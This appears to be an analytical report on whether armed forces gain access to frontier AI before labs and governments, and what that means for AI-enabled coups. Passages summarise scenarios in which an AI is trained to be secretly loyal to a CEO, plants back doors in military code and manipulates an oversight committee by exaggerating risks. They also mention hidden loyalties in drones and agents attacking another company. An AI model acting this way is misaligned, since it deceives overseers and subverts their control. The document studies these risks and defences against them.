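Caution about autonomy fades more slowly. The Ukrainian ministry wants AI on every drone at the front, but still requires a human operator to make the final decision on a target. Practical worries support this rule as much as ethical ones. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might suffer an error and endanger friendly troops. Azhnyuk thinks Ukraine cannot keep the rule if Russia drops it, since a machine decides in microseconds and a person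 takes minutes or longer. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

Factory capacity still limits how quickly weapons arrive in wartime. In 2024 Ukraine ordered more than 200 reconnaissance drones from the American company Shield AI, which could then build 120 a year. Even with an emergency decree, the last of them would have taken at least 20 months to arrive unless the company expanded its plant. Components are also scarce, because China has banned the export of important drone and electronic parts to Ukraine. Hardware limits the AI that drones can use as well. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars cannot carry the chips that a frontier model needs, and it cannot use a model in a distant data centre once a jammer cuts the link.

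Software, rather than urgency, shortened training for pilots, but training did not get shorter for the people who support them. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that for each mission he gets a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts he has never met. It covers air defences, satellite images and radar. A long-range strike therefore involves many people in several organisations, and a plotter who wanted to use such weapons at home would have to recruit them, deceive them or find an AI that could do their work.

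### Do crises weaken safeguards?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in a Forethought paper that a crisis could lead armed forces to deploy AI without proper vetting, because a government that fears for its existence may see a badly vetted weapon as the lesser evil. In their hypothetical example, officials buy robot soldiers amid rising tension with a rival power and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then follow some illegal orders. Officials could easily dismiss as speculation the objection that haste makes a coup more likely.

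The evidence partly supports the claim that war shortens the delay. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) quotes the analyst Rob Lee as saying that Russia is using drones with AI against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia, although their target recognition still makes many errors. Israel's intelligence unit reportedly put surveillance data on a commercial cloud against the supplier's terms, and the supplier acted only after a newspaper had reported it. The United States fought with Anthropic's Claude while its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was calling the company a supply chain risk. This last example is weaker evidence, because Hegseth objected mainly to the limits Anthropic put on Claude's use, not to how well it worked.

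But soldiers limit how much war speeds up adoption, because they have strong reasons to reject a faulty weapon when its mistakes can kill them. Both armies in Ukraine abandoned early AI drones that missed their targets and bought drones controlled by cable instead. A pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly.

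Judging AI by its battle results protects a force against unreliable AI but hardly at all against disloyal AI. A drone with a hidden loyalty would fly, lock on and strike as well as any other, so it would rank just as high. To find the loyalty, somebody would have to examine the software or test it in situations that do not arise at the front, such as an order to attack the country's own parliament. Ukrainian makers encrypt their onboard software so that Russia cannot copy it, which presumably also means that a unit cannot inspect it without the maker's help. So war is likely to weaken the check for hidden loyalties, the safeguard that matters most against a coup, while better hit rates increase confidence in the AI.

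No army in these wars had machines that could replace its infantry, so none of the wars fully tests the Forethought claim. Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, as Ukraine does. Ukraine's forces use more than 70 AI systems, from a market with over 200 makers of AI drones. A single hidden loyalty could not reach most of these systems unless their makers shared a compromised component. But letting units buy their own weapons makes a Ukrainian brigade commander more independent of the capital than an American one. The state agency that places each order would at least see what he bought.

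### War speeds up everyone else too

Even if war brings advanced AI to soldiers sooner, it may also speed up the labs, intelligence services and heads of government, leaving officers no closer to overtaking them. One reason to expect this, according to Forethought, is that a head of state could use emergency powers to deploy AI with little oversight from the legislature or the courts.

There is some evidence that war helps companies. After meeting Palantir's chief executive in May 2026, Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that partners got to train their AI on real data from a modern war while Ukraine got new systems faster, The Insider reports. The Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, is an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and it developed the guidance itself. Among intelligence services, the examples are Israel's Unit 8200 and the NSA,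 which was reportedly using Mythos Preview by April 2026, less than two months after the strikes on Iran began. That timing may be a coincidence, since the NSA would have wanted the model anyway. None of the three wars provides an example of a head of government using the war to get a model before anyone else.

The strength of this reply depends on how much war shortens the response time as well as the lead. In the first section's invented example, a lab had a two-year lead and needed six months to prepare a defence, so it finished eighteen months before field units could use the model. If war halves both periods, the lab still finishes nine months ahead. Officers can use the model before the defence is ready only if war cuts the lead by more than a factor of four relative to the response time. Ukraine's experience with cheap drones shows that a cut of this size is possible for some weapons,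 but the Iran war gives no evidence of one for frontier models.

The assumption that war speeds up the response is less safe. Taking a model away from soldiers is harder while they are fighting with it. Hegseth wanted to get rid of Claude, and the war was one reason he could not do so at once. A lab that detected a plot in a military headquarters during a war would have to persuade a government to cut off a system that the government's own operations depended on. War could therefore slow the response while it shortens the lead, and the reply does not account for this.

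The frontier labs do hold the best models, though. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to build new models, and most of the understanding of their strengths and weaknesses, sits inside those labs. The timing of the Iran war supports this. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Three or four days later, in the heaviest combat use of frontier AI so far, Central Command was choosing targets with a Claude model that Anthropic had already put on classified networks. That model was almost certainly an older one, a generation behind what Anthropic's staff had.

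War shortens the fielding delay most, especially for cheap weapons that a front-line unit can order and try out, and for software that staff officers already have on their screens. It shortens the access delay much less. Israel's access delay was short because its military rented what anyone could rent, and the American one stayed at its peacetime length for months into the war. Ukrainian front-line units come closest to an exception to the usual order. They got automated guidance before most of the world's headquarters had any use for it, but the companies that write the software had it first. No military unit in any of the three wars got a frontier model before the lab that made it.

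## Is the order the same in China and in countries without frontier labs?

In the United States, the labs have the best AI first, and the armed forces wait months for a copy. This is because American companies train the strongest models and keep them on computers they control, so they decide who may use them. China has strong labs too, but *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most of them publish their models for anyone to download. Most other countries have no strong labs.

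### What the Chinese army has asked for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, posts around 25,000 purchase notices a day on a procurement website, which researchers use to work out when the army became interested in commercial AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By March, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for hacking and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models. Its requirements included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

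*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) summarises further examples that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November 2026. The table combines them with the earlier examples.

| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM models, made by the Beijing company Zhipu, on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber range that works with DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
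| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for radar and infrared research using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, and analysis of flight paths and images, using DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system on which developers can work with Qwen and DeepSeek | IANS |
| May, apparently 2026 | Four families of Chinese models on a network with no internet connection, to write software and build AI agents | IANS |

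Other units have asked for DeepSeek to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda. Most of this work resembles what American staff do with GenAI.mil and Maven. The cyber range matters more for the timing argument, because most of the fielding delay doesn't apply to hacking.

### What a purchase notice proves

A procurement notice shows that a unit wanted something on a certain day, but the supplier may have delivered it late, delivered something worse or never delivered it. McFaul and Bresnick warn that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about how far the PLA has adopted AI. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, treat thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 as a guide to the PLA's "priorities and ambitions". The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

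Contract awards are better evidence than requests, because a supplier has at least agreed to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. These all predate R1, so they are weak evidence about language models. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of notices involving DeepSeek over six months, and private companies had won most of the contracts. They acknowledge that this is a tiny number beside 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind their work, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

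Even the number of notices is uncertain. IANS describes a request dated 10 July, with no year given, for a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The same phrases appear in the Anhui notice of March 2025, so the army may have ordered two ranges, or two groups of researchers may have described the same project.

The procurement notices can also understate what the PLA has. Secret purchases would not appear on a public website, and a unit can download a free model onto servers it already owns without buying anything. The best sign of actual use comes from a senior engineer at the state-owned institute in Shenyang that designs fighter aircraft, who told Chinese media in May 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. That was a little over three months after R1 came out, but designers at a state company may face fewer restrictions than soldiers on a secret network.

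### What slows the PLA

The PLA needs chips to run these models. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s was seeking a chip that American export rules restrict. Many notices require Chinese technology instead, and Reuters found that organisations linked to the PLA were seeking and using Huawei's chips. Cheung and Lau still list limited computing power among the army's unsolved problems. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous platforms, but they found that a smaller DeepSeek model reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

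Chinese defence institutes also reported that DeepSeek's response times varied, that its results were hard to reproduce on a strained network and that the trials had used too few samples. The PLA has little combat experience and lacks some of the data it would need to train military AI, such as classified images of weapons and the radar signatures of different systems, according to The Decoder's summary of an article by CSET researchers. Ukraine's drone makers, by contrast, get such data from the front every day.

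Secrecy is also an obstacle, but some Chinese units have found a way around it. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, judged outside models unsuitable for classified material. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. This is a form of *distillation*, or training a small model on the output of a stronger one. Reuters found distillation in many of the more than 80 Chinese papers and patents it reviewed, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Distillation gives armed forces some of a foreign lab's capability even when the lab refuses to sell to them, but not necessarily quickly. The unit's paper appeared in 2025, more than two years after GPT-3.5 was released.

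### Is the Chinese delay shorter than the American one?

The PLA asked for DeepSeek about two months after R1's release. That isn't directly comparable with the five months Claude took to reach American classified networks or the fourteen GPT-4 took, because the American figures run to the day of access. A Chinese request is closer to the Pentagon's announcement that it would add ChatGPT to its portal, where access opened 203 days later. If the Anhui unit waited as long after its request, it got DeepSeek nearly nine months after R1's release, between the two American delays. The January 2026 request for servers also suggests that, a year after R1, part of the PLA was still assembling the computers it needed to build with these models.

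Many Chinese experts writing between 2020 and 2022 feared that the Chinese military (PLA) trailed the American military in fielding AI, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. CSET's newer work reports that the PLA is building prototypes and buying quickly, but nobody has published a fielding date that would show which military is slower, so their delays could be about the same.

In China, too, companies get advanced AI before the armed forces. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial labs, rather than the government, develop the country's most capable models. A lab's staff can use a model before its release, but Chinese labs do not appear to have published dates that show how long this period lasts. At Anthropic, 42 days passed between Claude Mythos Preview's first wide use inside the company and its announcement. Once a Chinese lab publishes a model, its staff lose that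 head start, and the PLA waits only for its own approvals and hardware.

Some Chinese models are closed. Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through its own servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so an army that wanted it on a secret network would have to make a deal with the company, as the Pentagon does with OpenAI. The PLA may also have closer contacts with labs than its purchases show. The House committees reported that people associated with a bureau of its Cyberspace Force, which is thought to handle signals intelligence and hacking, had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that this amounted to a channel between the two, and they did not describe the conversations. If there is such a channel, the most likely early user in the PLA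 is a cyber unit, much as the NSA was an early user in the United States.

### Models that anyone can copy

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help. This removes most of the steps in the American access delay for a closed network. An officer can download the files, carry them to the network on a disk and load them. The army doesn't need a contract or cleared engineers from the lab, and the lab never learns that the army has its model.

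The army still has to approve the software, so "at once" is only the technical minimum. After that, its main disadvantage is that the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones. Researchers measure this gap by how long open models take to reach a level closed models already reached.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated 4.4 months in September, based on the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

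Open-weight models seem to be further behind closed models in hacking, the skill most useful to a small group of officers. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The latest published measurement, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 16 October 2026), reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

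Other work suggests that these estimates are too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Tom's Hardware projected in November that tighter controls on chips and distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. It also cited a large difference in scores on one widely used index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model had 47.

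The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China think the gap is already too small to rely on. Their joint report cites an American lab's finding that Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release five months before. The chairmen want stricter rules on Chinese AI, so they have a reason to stress the threat. But their claim differs only slightly from Epoch's. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and nearly six after Anthropic's staff first had wide use of it.

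If the American lab's finding is right, officers anywhere could have had hacking ability close to that of Mythos Preview by September 2026, about five months after the NSA was reportedly using the original. They could also have removed the model's safeguards, which the committee estimates would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

At the four-month doubling time used earlier, a four-month gap halves the length of task a model can complete, and a seven-month gap cuts it by a factor of 3.4. If an army also took two months to approve each new open model, it would be six to nine months behind the best closed models. That delay is not much longer than Claude took to reach the American classified networks.

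The largest open models need a lot of hardware to run. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3, one of the strongest, has 64 or more AI chips, although other software can run it on as few as eight of a large recent type. The PLA laboratory in the table wanted sixteen older chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leading model in Mozilla's comparison, a bigger difference than the four-month estimate implies. An army with modest computers therefore waits longer than the published gap, until somebody makes a good enough smaller model.

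### Countries with no lab of their own

The timing argument is weaker in countries where no domestic company trains frontier models, because such companies are the group that most reliably gets the models first. How much of it still holds there depends on how the army obtains its AI, which varies widely among these countries.

Israel has one of the world's strongest armies but no frontier lab. The main check on the AI it rented during the war in Gaza came from abroad, when Microsoft withdrew services from a defence unit. If the unit had been running an open model on its own servers, Microsoft could not have switched it off. Ukraine's forces buy much of their AI from domestic drone companies, so local firms still have it before the soldiers do, but the software guides cheap drones and cannot plan an operation or break into a network.

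Mali is more typical of the countries where a military coup is a real danger. Its army seized power in 2020 and again in 2021, and frontier AI played no part in either coup. The country's best-known purchase since then is Turkish Bayraktar drones, which began arriving in 2022 and which crews on the ground operate.

An army like Mali's could now download the same models as the PLA, but the president's office, the intelligence service and the opposition could download them on the same day. Nobody inside the country then has a lead, so the timing argument's third premise, that the lead exceeds the response time, fails however quickly the civilians respond. The officers' opponents could also use hacking tools that run on these models. An attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese open-source tool of this kind, running on a DeepSeek model, according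 to public reports that the House committees cite. The military's advantage would lie in its servers, trained staff and existing access to state networks, which may be scarce elsewhere in a poor country's government.

Civilians could still have better models than plotters. A ministry can openly rent the newest closed model from a foreign lab, while officers planning a coup have reason to avoid a service whose supplier can read their requests and report them. If they use only open models on their own machines, they are four to seven months behind what the ministry can rent, by the estimates above. This is an inference from incentives, and careless plotters might use the rented model anyway, perhaps hiding their purpose.

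For hacking, the civilians' lead also depends on a foreign company. Anthropic and OpenAI give their strongest hacking functions only to customers they choose, so a small country's government can use them to repair its networks only if the lab accepts it as a customer. If the lab refuses, the government has the same open model as the officers.

In countries without frontier labs, how long officers wait for advanced AI depends partly on foreign governments, which control exports of chips and sometimes of models. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models, which could push these countries' armies back to renting models or using older open ones. But neither an export ban nor a new licence disables a copy that an army has already installed.

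## Would those who are ahead stop a military bid?

Having a better model than the army's helps a lab or a president stop a coup only if they learn of the plot, want to stop it, and have a way to use the model that works before the officers have won. The timing argument's third and fourth premises assume all of this.

How long a response takes depends on whether the coup relies on soldiers or robots. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so plotters try to make each unit believe that the others have already joined. They may call the senior commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone there supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson told Filan that he found Singh's thesis fairly convincing. To stop such a coup, a defender mainly needs to get a believable denial to the undecided units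 within hours. But a denial has no effect on robots that simply follow a general's orders. Stopping them requires a way to switch them off or a force that can beat them, and either could take years to prepare.

### What a lab could see and do

Frontier labs have the best models but no troops. Filan asked whether an arms manufacturer had ever used its own weapons to seize power, and Davidson knew of no case. He said that weapons need soldiers, and the armed forces train those soldiers to respect the law. An army also buys from several companies, which would all have to conspire. AI could remove both obstacles if autonomous weapons replaced the soldiers and one lab's models designed most of the weapons. For now both remain, and they limit a lab that wants to stop a general from seizing power as much as one that wants to seize it.

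A lab might not hear of a plot at all. It can monitor requests that reach its own servers, but it probably sees little of how a model is used on a classified government network beyond what its cleared engineers come across. Most coups succeed or fail in less than a week, and labs and their partners have sometimes taken at least that long to notice or stop trouble even on systems they run. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit 50 days after a newspaper described what the unit was doing.

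Most lab executives would probably want to stop a general from seizing power, since a military government could take over their company. But a lab that opposes the armed forces can lose defence work, as Anthropic did. Davidson expects that a few competing labs would have little bargaining power if a government demanded AI without safeguards. Segal thinks the balance of power between AI firms and the state is unsettled in the United States, and cites the Anthropic dispute as evidence. A lab that suspected a senior officer of planning a coup would also have to accuse one of its own customer's leaders.

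Having the better model may also not be enough to stop a coup. Filan asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a president whose robots obeyed only him. Davidson answered that the government controls the robots, so nobody else can install different software on them. A lab facing a general would have the same problem. It could try to hack the robots, but that would be a crime, and it would look like a coup by the lab to anyone who hadn't seen proof of the plot.

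### A private army

Forethought describes how a lab could build its own military force. Raising an army today takes many people and a long time, so the state would notice and stop it. If AI could do the design work and run the factories, the lab would not need workers who might report the plot.

In Forethought's example, an AI company automates its own research, then other office work, then manual work. It replaces all its employees and makes years' worth of inventions in months. It takes in trillions of dollars and spends it on factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones to "neutralise" key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

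The company builds its factories in the open and keeps only the last step secret. Forethought therefore recommends that governments supervise a factory according to what it could make, whatever its official purpose.

The scenario has no dates, so it does not show whether the drones would be ready in time to stop anyone else. The executive's drones would have to find particular officials and control a city with no human help, which no company's drones can do. That is a bigger obstacle than the number of drones, since Ukraine has launched Hornets by the thousand, but with people choosing the targets. Even if AI cut the design work to three months, and converting the factories, testing the drones and making enough of them took only nine more, the lab would need a year. At most 54 days separated the first wide use of Mythos Preview at Anthropic from its reported use at the NSA, so the response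 would take nearly seven times as long as that lead. The drones would be ready well before an infantry brigade had robots, but long after officers in a cyber unit had a model as good as the lab's.

Davidson was unsure whether anybody could seize power this way without first getting AI into official institutions. He said the idea depends on "super genius AIs" achieving a great deal with relatively little physical infrastructure. In the version he described to Filan, the plotter gets the automated factories approved as part of a military research project. An officer could do this as well as a president could. Forethought likewise imagines a senior military official who abuses procurement procedures to build a personal guard. An officer could therefore seize power first through a secret build-up, if he had a good enough model and the lab did not know what he was designing with it.

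In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a view in which those who are ahead could respond almost immediately. Holders of the "dominance doctrine" expect whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every field, to be able to overpower everyone else easily. Amadori and colleagues point out that this would make "snap coups" possible, because whoever controlled the system could subvert any political or military authority. If so, a lead of weeks might be enough to stop a military bid. But the person in control might not be the one who built the system. Amadori and colleagues suggest that an engineer or an outside hacker could plant a back door. That hacker could be an officer in a cyber unit.

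By contrast, holders of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many jobs without giving anyone a decisive military advantage. If they are right, the first premise of the timing argument is false, because there is no decisive capability for a lab to get first.

### A chief executive as dictator

A company head might also take power without an army. Kastner (2025) imagines this in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, written for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios. In July 2027 the head of an invented company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will soon nationalise the company or push him aside. He has an AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. In August he gets a few compliant employees to give this AI more permissions by telling them he is investigating spies. It then trains the company's next model to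 be secretly loyal to him. When the president sets up an oversight committee later that year, the AI it supervises is already loyal to the company head.

The armed forces come last, in late 2028, when the Pentagon asks OpenBrain's AI to write narrower software for its weapons because it is reluctant to connect the AI too closely to them. Nobody at the Pentagon finds the back doors in the code. The executive could now use the weapons for a coup, but he doesn't bother, because he can replace the president's advisers with his own people and rule through the president.

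In this story the military does get decisive AI too late, and the country still ends up with a dictator. But more than a year passes between the secret training and the back doors, and during that time officers command ordinary soldiers while the executive has no weapons. He is safe because nobody knows what he has done, and because ambitious people listen to his AI. When some members of the oversight committee consider grabbing more power, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It might do the same to a general who asked its advice, but if a general planned a coup without it, the executive would have no forces of his own to resist.

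Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming AI does not itself take over from humans. Their estimates would be higher if they included several people seizing power together. Davidson told Filan that he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 10 per cent, an estimate as rough as his 10 per cent for an AI-enabled coup in the United States. Adjusting for his estimate of an AI takeover lowers the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator to between 1.8 and 18 per cent overall.

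The team calls these figures guesses, and Kastner considers his story just one of a few he finds about equally likely. Even at 20 per cent, the top of the range, a company head becomes dictator in only one in five of the futures in which AI does not take over. In the rest, something else has to stop any officers who want to seize power, so lab takeovers give the timing argument only limited support.

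Kastner's story also depends on assumptions that may be false. In it, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, and he thinks a takeover would be harder if several companies stayed close together. The story also assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check what its goals are. Kastner sees a tension between these last two assumptions, because the executive couldn't reliably tell a loyal AI from one pretending to be loyal, which might deter a cautious plotter. Kastner also thinks a sufficiently concerned government should be able to stop insiders from making an AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing the wrong goals by accident.

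### Presidents and their officers

A president who hears of a plot in time needs very little AI to stop it. He can dismiss the general behind it, order other units to protect the capital and tell the country what is happening. He also has the clearest motive, since he would lose office. But he depends on the security services, the armed forces or a lab to warn him, and any of them may include plotters.

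Once robots have replaced many soldiers, dismissing a general may not be enough, because he may still be able to control the machines. A president could guard against this by having the robots obey him personally. But Forethought warns that this flawed command structure would let a head of state stage a coup. It protects him from disloyal officers, but it also leaves loyal ones unable to refuse him. Davidson told Filan that Trump had run into friction with the military when he wanted its help in deterring protests. A president whose robot force was built to obey him would not face that friction.

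A president might not need the generals' consent to seize power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the government has taken control of AI development, and only a few senior officials, including the president, have access to the best hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, he breaks into a wide range of the military's AI systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

These are all executive coups, but in each the president gets his force from the military. Somebody inside the armed forces usually has to buy the systems and set them up, so it is hard to say who moved first. Davidson thought these staff were better placed than commanders to tamper with military AI. He also argued that when a government automates its military, it decides in advance whom the military would support in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody has discussed the question. The officials and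 contractors who write the specifications could make that decision in their own favour.

Suppose a president demands an automated guard that answers only to him. The colonel in charge of buying it specifies a maintenance account that can override the president's orders, and keeps the password. In June the president uses the guard to close the legislature. In July the colonel locks him out and takes over. This is not a military-first seizure, because the president had already used AI to take control. If the colonel had used the same password to take over in May, it would have been one. So even if the timing argument is right that a president would move first, an officer could still end up running the country.

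A military seizure of power can also look like an executive one. Officers could persuade a weak president to sign emergency orders and then rule in his name. Anyone who counted coups by who signed the orders would blame the executive.

Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup, because their leaders already hold most of the power they would need. Segal has little doubt that the Chinese Communist Party commands China's technology firms. Such a ruler could probably insist on military AI that obeyed him sooner than an American president could, which would leave officers less time to act on their own. He would still need technical staff to install it.

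### Intelligence services inside the military

The claim that others would get advanced AI before the military and could therefore stop it is weakest for intelligence services. Nine of the eighteen organisations in the American intelligence community are part of the Defense Department, including the intelligence branches of the armed services and the NSA, which was reportedly using Mythos Preview within days of its announcement. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) are outside the department.

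The overlap is closest in hacking. Every head of Cyber Command since the government set it up in 2010 has also led the NSA, an arrangement that officials call the "dual hat". General Joshua Rudd held both posts in May 2026. Some officials have argued for splitting the posts, partly because spies want to stay hidden in a foreign network while a military command may want to disrupt it. In 2016 Congress barred the Pentagon from ending the arrangement until the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff certified that a split would not harm Cyber Command.

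Giving the NSA a model early therefore puts one part of the military ahead of another. The NSA might help to stop a plot by infantry officers, since it could notice tampering with the secret networks it protects. But plotters in the NSA or Cyber Command would have the best tools available to anyone in uniform, and their own colleagues would be responsible for noticing an intrusion. Forethought's story of the hacked AI adviser begins with such a group.

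The dual hat, under which one person leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, gives a plotter in that job more power, but it also lets the president remove the head of both by dismissing one person. In April 2025 Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who then held both posts. Below the top, the two organisations have different staff and legal powers, so plotters in one would still have to hide from the other.

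The NSA also doesn't normally look for coups at home, and the law restricts what it may do with Americans' communications. The FBI and the armed services' own investigators are more likely to look into a suspicious general, but it isn't clear that they have had early access to anything like Mythos.

### Defence without a rival seizure

A defender of the timing argument could reply that nobody has to seize power to stop the officers. A government with better AI could look for signs of a plot and repair the networks that plotters would need, without changing anyone's powers. This is the strongest version of the argument because it doesn't depend on a dictator having seized power before the military could.

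The reply is right that several responses are quick and legal. The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from the decision to act.

| Response | Who could carry it out | What has to exist first | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell undecided units that the coup lacks support | A head of government or loyal commanders | A channel the plotters do not control | Hours |
| Dismiss or arrest the plotters | A head of government, courts, police | Evidence, and people willing to enforce the order | Hours to days |
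| Withdraw the AI that the plotters use | The lab or the government | Technical control, and permission under the contract | Hours to days |
| Switch off autonomous weapons | Officials outside the plot | An off-switch in each weapon | Minutes |
| Repair flaws in military networks | The NSA, military network staff, labs | A model at least as good as the plotters' | Months |
| Build a rival force | A lab or a head of government | Factories, and drones that do not exist yet | A year or more |

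The quick responses must be prepared in advance. Forethought recommends that every autonomous weapon have a remote off-switch that is under human control and works without the weapon's own AI. Davidson suggested to Filan that the government could run robots on two labs' models, with OpenAI's steering the robot, for example, and Anthropic's able to shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both models. Designers have to build in such a check before the robots reach the troops.

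Anyone trying to stop a coup also needs evidence of it. Forethought suggests that developers set up their AI systems to alert several independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Having several recipients matters for a military model because the user's commanding officer, if alerted alone, might be leading the plot. Forethought's list of people who should receive sensitive information about AI includes legislators from every major party.

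But a model may not recognise a request as part of a coup. An officer who asks how to secure a capital's radio stations may be planning an exercise about a foreign city. Forethought admits that a single conversation may look harmless when the whole series does not, and recommends that developers log how their models are used and have people check the logs against each user's duties. A review a month later would catch a plot that took a year to prepare, but it would come too late to stop a small group that decided and acted within a week. The logs would also not cover officers who ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

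Repairing networks is the response that depends most on the lead. If defenders find and fix the flaws before plotters can look for them, as Forethought recommends, the plotters' hacking tools are much less useful. But the armed forces' network defenders are themselves part of the armed forces, and they could keep a few of the flaws they find for later instead of reporting them. Forethought therefore wants several parties to monitor the defenders as well.

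Repairs also do little against someone who uses his access lawfully. A general with authority over an AI adviser doesn't have to hack it.

### Is anyone preparing?

Governments and labs have started on the repairs to keep out criminals and foreign states. Their efforts include Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's access programme for defenders and the cyber-defence parts of Trump's June order. These would also hinder a plotter who had to break in from outside, such as an officer in one command who wanted to corrupt another command's systems.

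There is much less sign of preparation against plots from within. No government appears to have announced a programme that uses AI to detect a military coup, or a rule that military AI must report a request for help with one. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that existing rules on AI behaviour were not designed with coups in mind, because AI systems were too weak to help much with one. Models have become far better at hacking since then, but the Pentagon's supplier rules have moved in a different direction. A lab could still object to a coup under Hegseth's "any lawful use" terms, since a coup is unlawful. But under Trump's June memorandum the lab would need the government's approval to switch the system off, and the officials who give it might be among the plotters.

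The requirement has a reasonable purpose, since soldiers need to know that their software will work in battle, and a company executive who could switch off the army's AI would be dangerous too. The memorandum could have met both concerns by giving that power to a body outside both the company and the chain of command, such as a court. Forethought suggests that courts might be able to veto unlawful orders to large groups of autonomous weapons.

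One Pentagon policy, its May agreements with eight companies, comes close to what Forethought recommends. The agreements limit how far one lab's hidden loyalty could spread and would let the department check one company's model with another's, but they do nothing to stop an officer who commands the systems openly.

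## Does a military bid need the best AI at all?

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 229 times that officers overthrew governments between 1950 and 2017, all without advanced AI. The timing argument's first premise is that AI above some level, the decisive capability, will settle such contests in future. Whether late access keeps officers from taking power then depends on what the AI would do for them, which in turn depends on how officers win coups now.

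### How officers win

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh sees a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such games as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". He rejects two common explanations of why some coups succeed, that the stronger or more skilful side wins, as in a battle, and that success goes to whoever persuades most officers that the cause is right, as in an election. He draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000.

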